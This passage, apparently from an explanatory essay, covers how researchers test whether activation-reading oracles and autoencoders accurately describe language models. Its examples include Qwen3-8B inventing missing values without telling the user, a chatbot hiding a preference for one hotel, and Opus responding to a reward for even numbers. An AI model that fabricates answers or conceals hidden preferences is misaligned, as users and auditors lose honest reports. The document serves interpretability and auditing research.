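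The simplest way to filter out wrong answers is to ask the same question repeatedly. In one of the secret-word tests in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, this filter would keep about 183 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, and discard about 280 correct answers.

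*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compares five ways of estimating confidence, using four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models and 6,000 samples for each combination. The best choice depends on what the auditor already knows:

- If the auditor can list the possible secret words, it is best to have the oracle score each one. This gave the highest accuracy for every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method.
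- If the oracle has to answer freely, agreement among twenty samples gave the best-calibrated confidence, after tuning on just five known secret words.
- With a set of known answers to adjust it, the probability of a single answer worked as well as agreement, at a twentieth of the cost.

These results are encouraging for a fix that takes little effort, but they come from a task with one short answer that researchers can verify. An oracle can give consistent answers that are all wrong. The one that answered "10" to every arithmetic problem would have passed any test of agreement. Tuning confidence also requires known answers to similar questions, so confidence tuned on secret words may be of little use for judging whether a model is trying to deceive its user.

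Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their measure of evaluation awareness. If it flags 20% of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure only to compare sets of transcripts.

When an assistant gives no calibrated confidence, the best guide to whether its answer is right is its record on similar questions. There is hardly any such record for the questions that matter most in an audit. If an oracle reports that the hotel chatbot is hiding a preference for the Aurora, the operator has good reason to investigate but can't tell from the answer how likely it is to be true.

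## Checking an answer against the model it describes

When an assistant reports that the hotel chatbot favours the Aurora, the operator can check the report by testing the chatbot. A test can show that the answer predicts the chatbot's behaviour, that the activation contains the information, or that the information causes the behaviour. Each of these is harder to show than the one before.

If the chatbot then recommends the Aurora, the answer has correctly predicted its behaviour. The information is present in the activation if the activation alone is enough to tell a chatbot that favours the Aurora from one that favours the Bela Vista. The information drives the behaviour if changing that part of the activation changes the recommendation.

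An answer about a model's preferences can pass an easier test and fail a harder one. Text recovered from the activations may be enough to predict what the model recommends to a customer, and the model can have a preference that doesn't affect its recommendation. A correct answer can also look like a failed prediction, for example when the model does have the preference but recommends something else because of the customer's budget.

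### Watching what the model does

The easiest check is to let the subject model continue and compare its behaviour with the answer. This shows at most that the answer predicts behaviour, and only if the researcher also tests cases where the model behaves differently.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a natural language autoencoder can reveal invented facts. They wrote 62 office tasks, such as looking up an identifier, that Qwen3-8B couldn't complete because needed information was missing. They kept the tasks where Qwen reliably made up the missing value without disclosing this in its answer. A language model then checked the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations at the made-up value for signs that Qwen internally represented the value as false, such as a reference to "mock license records". This check gave false positives in about 1% of cases where Qwen had invented nothing.

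Because that rate is low, a positive result is evidence about Qwen's behaviour, but it doesn't show that Qwen's activations contained the knowledge that the value was false. The conversation shows that the lookup failed, so a verbalizer that recovered this part of the text could infer that the value was false.

### Changing the prompt

A researcher can also change one detail of the prompt and see whether the behaviour and the assistant's answer both change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and Opus replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", where the activations can't yet depend on that word. This suggests that Opus hadn't inferred from the vodka that the user was Russian. When the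 researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Opus still replied in Russian.

They then searched the descriptions for language names in five transcripts where Opus switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the right language well before Opus used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The descriptions therefore predicted which language Opus would switch to, but they may not predict whether it will switch at all, because all five transcripts contain a switch.

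Opus seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language before the prompt gave any plausible clue to it. The researchers suspected that prompts in the training data had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language, and they later found matching examples. Opus also repeatedly wrote 48 as the answer to a problem after calculating 24, and the descriptions helped the researchers trace this fault to the training data as well.

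The faulty training data is the most convincing evidence in the language case, because it was found outside the activations and the guess could easily have been wrong. The data explains why Opus switched languages, but training on it could cause the switch whether or not the descriptions were accurate at any particular token. To show that the information at those tokens caused the reply, the researchers would have had to remove it from the activations and check whether Opus then answered in English.

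In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether reading activations helps predict the effect of a prompt change. They built an agent that looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and edits prompts to find the cause. In one example, a model misstated the range of a function, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake.

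Each edit is paired with a claim that it will make the behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. *Would this change your answer?* counts the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. For example, if a model misstates the range in 80% of its replies, the claim is true if the edit lowers that rate to 20% and false if the edit lowers it to 70%. A drop to 45% is too ambiguous to use. The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought each of those edits worth trying.

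Bazzani and Mossing report that agents with tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the results no better than agents that read only the transcript. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would do with a different prompt. This is plausible, since an activation comes from one run on one prompt, and the effect of removing a word depends partly on computations that did not occur in that run.

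The paper's own test of misleading hints weakly supports this idea. In 438 cases, Qwen chose the wrong option marked by the hint, but answered correctly without the hint. In another 438, it gave the same wrong answer with or without the hint. Both groups contain the same kind of hint, so recovering the text isn't enough to tell them apart. Training beyond the first 100 steps raised the scores no more than the improved recipe had. Editing the prompt is preferable whenever possible because it directly measures an effect that the assistant can only estimate.

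### Editing a description and inserting the result

To show that information inside the subject model drives its behaviour, a researcher has to change that information. A natural language autoencoder makes this convenient because its reconstructor turns text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to change the "rabbit" rhyme in Opus 4.6's couplet about a carrot.

They edited the description of the activation at the line break so that it fitted a different rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then produced one vector from the original description and another from the edited one:

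$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes whatever they have in common, including errors that the reconstructor makes in both. The researchers added the difference to the real activation at the line break and left every other token unchanged. They used norm-matched addition, which rescales the difference to the activation's length, and multiplied the rescaled difference by a strength $\alpha$. Suppose the real activation $h$ has one number for rabbits and one for mice, and equals (5, 0). If the two reconstructions are (3, 1) and (1, 3), subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 2). With $\alpha = 0.5$, the edited activation is about (3.2, 1.8), so the rabbit number is still larger. With $\alpha = 1$, it is about (1.5, 3.5), so the mouse number is larger.

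About half of the attempts worked. In one of them, Opus ended the couplet with "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and used "mouse" and "house" about equally often. But fewer than 80% of its lines ended in either word, and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit shows that the vector can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that Opus had planned to use "rabbit", because the edited description contains the word "mouse", and a strong enough push towards mice might produce "mouse" in any poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise this problem, and another of their experiments avoids it.

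That experiment used the prompt in which Opus is asked for an odd number but rewarded for even ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of the activation at the end of the line of code that sets the reward. They averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token only. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit didn't add a request for odd numbers, so it probably worked by changing how Opus represented the reward.

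This is the best evidence in the paper that a description captured something Opus used. But the behaviour is fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the prompt greatly changes how often Opus gives even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weak control. Changing an unrelated word in the same descriptions would be a stricter one.

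### Changing the activation until the answer changes

A question-answering assistant has no reconstructor, but it can still guide an edit. The researcher asks a question $q$, chooses the answer $a^*$ that the assistant should give, and calculates how to change the activation to make that answer more likely:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla_h \log p(a^* \mid h, q)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ has one entry for each number in the activation, which measures how much a small increase in that number would raise the log probability of the chosen answer. The step size $\eta$ keeps each change small. If the assistant's answer is based on information that the subject uses, editing the activation to change that answer should also change the subject's behaviour.

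Pan and colleagues introduced this form of steering and used it, among other things, to reduce a model's social bias. They change the subject's weights, rather than a single activation, so that it produces activations for which the assistant gives the desired answer. They argue that successful steering is a sign that the assistant is reliable. It does show that the assistant's answers provide a useful training signal. But the new weights affect every later activation, so the experiment can't show what one particular activation contained or did.

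Choi and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B's activations to change what the model assumes about its user. For example, a user's description of themselves might suggest Switzerland, while the target is Lebanon. GPT-5.1 wrote ten questions whose answers fit Lebanon, and the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 steps to make the assistant give those answers. They then put the adjusted activations back into Llama and measured which country its behaviour implied.

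One experiment compared an assistant that receives activations from every layer of Llama with one that receives only those from layer 15. The two read Llama's assumptions about equally well. With the all-layer assistant, the answer changed almost at once and Llama's behaviour followed more gradually, usually reaching the target. With the single-layer assistant, the answer also changed as intended, but Llama's behaviour changed much less.

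The single-layer result shows that an edit can change what an assistant reports without much effect on the model being described. This may be because the gradient finds any change that alters the assistant's report, including changes that don't affect Llama's later layers. The all-layer edit also alters far more of Llama's state, which could make it more effective regardless of what the assistant has learned. But this can't be the whole explanation, because another assistant that read from every layer couldn't steer Llama either. It read the vectors that attention uses to find and carry information, and it identified Llama's assumptions about as well.

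An assistant's high score at reading a model's activations is a poor guide to whether edits made with that assistant will work. An assistant trained on Pan and colleagues' questions almost perfectly identified what Llama had inferred from users' self-descriptions, but it steered Llama less well than an assistant trained on questions about users.

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues designed the edit without using the assistant. They traced which of Llama's neurons contributed to its assumption about a user's country, and selected 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They raised the activity of these neurons while Llama read messages such as one about starting the day with kimchi stew. As they turned up the France neurons, both Llama and the assistant became more likely to give France as the user's country, although the assistant had never been trained on such edits.

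The message stayed the same, so its words can't explain why the assistant's answer changed. The change to the neurons must have reached the activations in a form the assistant could read. The experiment comes close to showing that Llama used the same information, but the neurons could have affected Llama's behaviour and the assistant's answer by separate routes. The researchers also chose the neurons by hand for only three countries, and strong artificial activity may be easier to read than an assumption Llama forms by itself.

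### What a failed intervention leaves open

In the neuron experiment, the assistant that read only layer 15 followed Llama's behaviour as well as the one that read all layers. Its earlier failure to steer Llama therefore showed only that it hadn't produced an effective edit, not that it couldn't read the relevant information.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar case. They replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited description, scaled to the original activation's length, but Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's planning. If they had tried only Opus, they might have concluded that the rabbit in the description didn't affect the rhyme.

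An intervention can fail because it targets the wrong layer, several tokens hold the same information, or the reconstruction is inaccurate. The model may also recover the original information from the prompt after the edit. For example, if someone removes the preference for the Aurora at one question mark, the chatbot can still attend to the operator's instruction when it writes its reply.

A failed check is weak evidence unless the researcher knows that the procedure can work. Before testing whether an autoencoder can report concepts inserted into Qwen, Bazzani and Mossing checked whether each inserted vector affected what Qwen wrote. They dropped the xylophone vector because it didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones, so an autoencoder's failure to mention them wouldn't have shown that it had missed anything.

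### Tracing an answer to its concepts

When a decoder answers from a short list of concepts, a researcher can look for the concepts behind an answer without altering the subject model. Huang and colleagues did this for 50 harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused, typically citing the user's safety. They asked their decoder, "Is the assistant more concerned about the user or itself?" About half the time, the decoder gave legal liability as the reason for the refusal. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility.

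Huang and colleagues call this independent evidence because the labels come from a different process than the decoder's answers. But the decoder gets all its information about Llama's activations from the same encoder, so the active concept is part of the decoder's input and not a second observation of Llama. Checking the answer against the list can show that the answer reflects the encoder's output, but not that the encoder represented Llama's activations correctly.

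Because the label also covers full stops, the concept may be active for many ordinary prompts. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with harmless requests. A suitable comparison would replace "Give me instructions to build a bomb" with "Give me instructions to build a birdhouse". Finding the concept in 48 of 50 harmful requests would mean almost nothing if it were also active for 45 of 50 harmless ones, but if it were active for only three, it would clearly be connected to something about the harmful requests.

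Even then, the connection might be to the topic rather than the reason for refusing, since harmful requests often involve crimes. The concept was active in nearly every case, but the decoder mentioned liability only about half of the time, so the concept's presence alone doesn't determine the answer. The question may also influence the answer by suggesting that the model could be concerned about itself. To find out whether legal concerns cause the refusals, one would have to weaken them in Llama's activations and see whether it refuses less often.

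The same paper has similar evidence from another case. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would make sense if the numbers were dates, since 11 September comes after 9 September. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in more than 90% of cases.

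These figures alone would be open to the same objections as the refusal figures. But in earlier work, Meng and colleagues found that neurons related to dates contribute to Llama's errors in such comparisons, and that suppressing those neurons corrects the errors. Their experiment changed Llama itself and didn't rely on the decoder, so it supports the claim that information about dates causes the mistake. The decoder's answer agrees with this result. Still, anyone who asked the decoder only once would probably have gotten an answer that didn't mention dates.

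### Testing one claim from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to the hotel chatbot, "Does the Aurora have a pool? Mum says I can choose if I finish my homework." An assistant reads the chatbot's activations on this message and reports, "The model thinks the user is a child." This claim is about the chatbot's assumption, so the customer's real age can't show whether the claim is true.

The researcher first writes a matching message from an adult, in which "my wife" replaces "Mum" and "my report" replaces "my homework". If the assistant answers "child" for both messages, or without any activations, the report has no value as evidence and there is no reason to continue. Otherwise, the remaining checks go from the easiest to the hardest:

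1. **See whether the answer predicts behaviour.** The researcher continues both conversations with "What could I do in Porto on a free evening?" and samples 20 replies to each. If the chatbot suggests port tastings to both customers equally often, the prediction has failed. Asking the chatbot directly how old the customer is would be a worse test. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a follow-up question lets a model combine clues that it hadn't combined before. The question about the evening carries some of the same risk, so the researcher also looks for signs of the assumption in the chatbot's first reply.

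2. **Change the prompt.** The researcher changes the clues one at a time, then changes something irrelevant, such as the pool to a gym. If removing "homework" makes the chatbot suggest port tastings but the assistant still answers "child", the answer doesn't track the chatbot's assumption. It also helps to find adults whom the chatbot mistakes for children. If the assistant answers "adult" for them, it is describing the customers and not the chatbot.

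3. **Trace the answer.** If the assistant works from a list of concepts, the researcher looks for one about children or school and tries it on messages from parents who are booking for a family. If the concept is just as active there, it marks a topic and gives no support to a claim about the user. The researcher can also set the concept to zero in the assistant's input. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that concept.

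4. **Keep the text and change the model.** A version of the chatbot that the researcher has fine-tuned to treat every customer as an adult reads the original message. If the assistant still answers "child" while this version suggests port tastings, it has probably inferred the customer's age from recovered text. If the answer changes to "adult", the activations contain information about how each version treats the customer. Passing this check is the best evidence so far that the information is present.

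5. **Change the activation.** The researcher builds a vector that turns "child" into "adult", either from an edited description or from the assistant's gradient, and adds it to the activations from the original message at several layers and strengths. For comparison, an edit of the same size changes an unrelated detail. To make sure that the method works on this chatbot, the researcher also uses it to change the city from Porto to Lisbon. If the chatbot starts to recommend hotels in Lisbon, but the edit to the customer's age changes only the assistant's answer and never the suggestions for the evening, the researcher should reject the claim that this information drives how the chatbot treats the customer. If the city doesn't change either, the experiment has failed and the claim remains untested.
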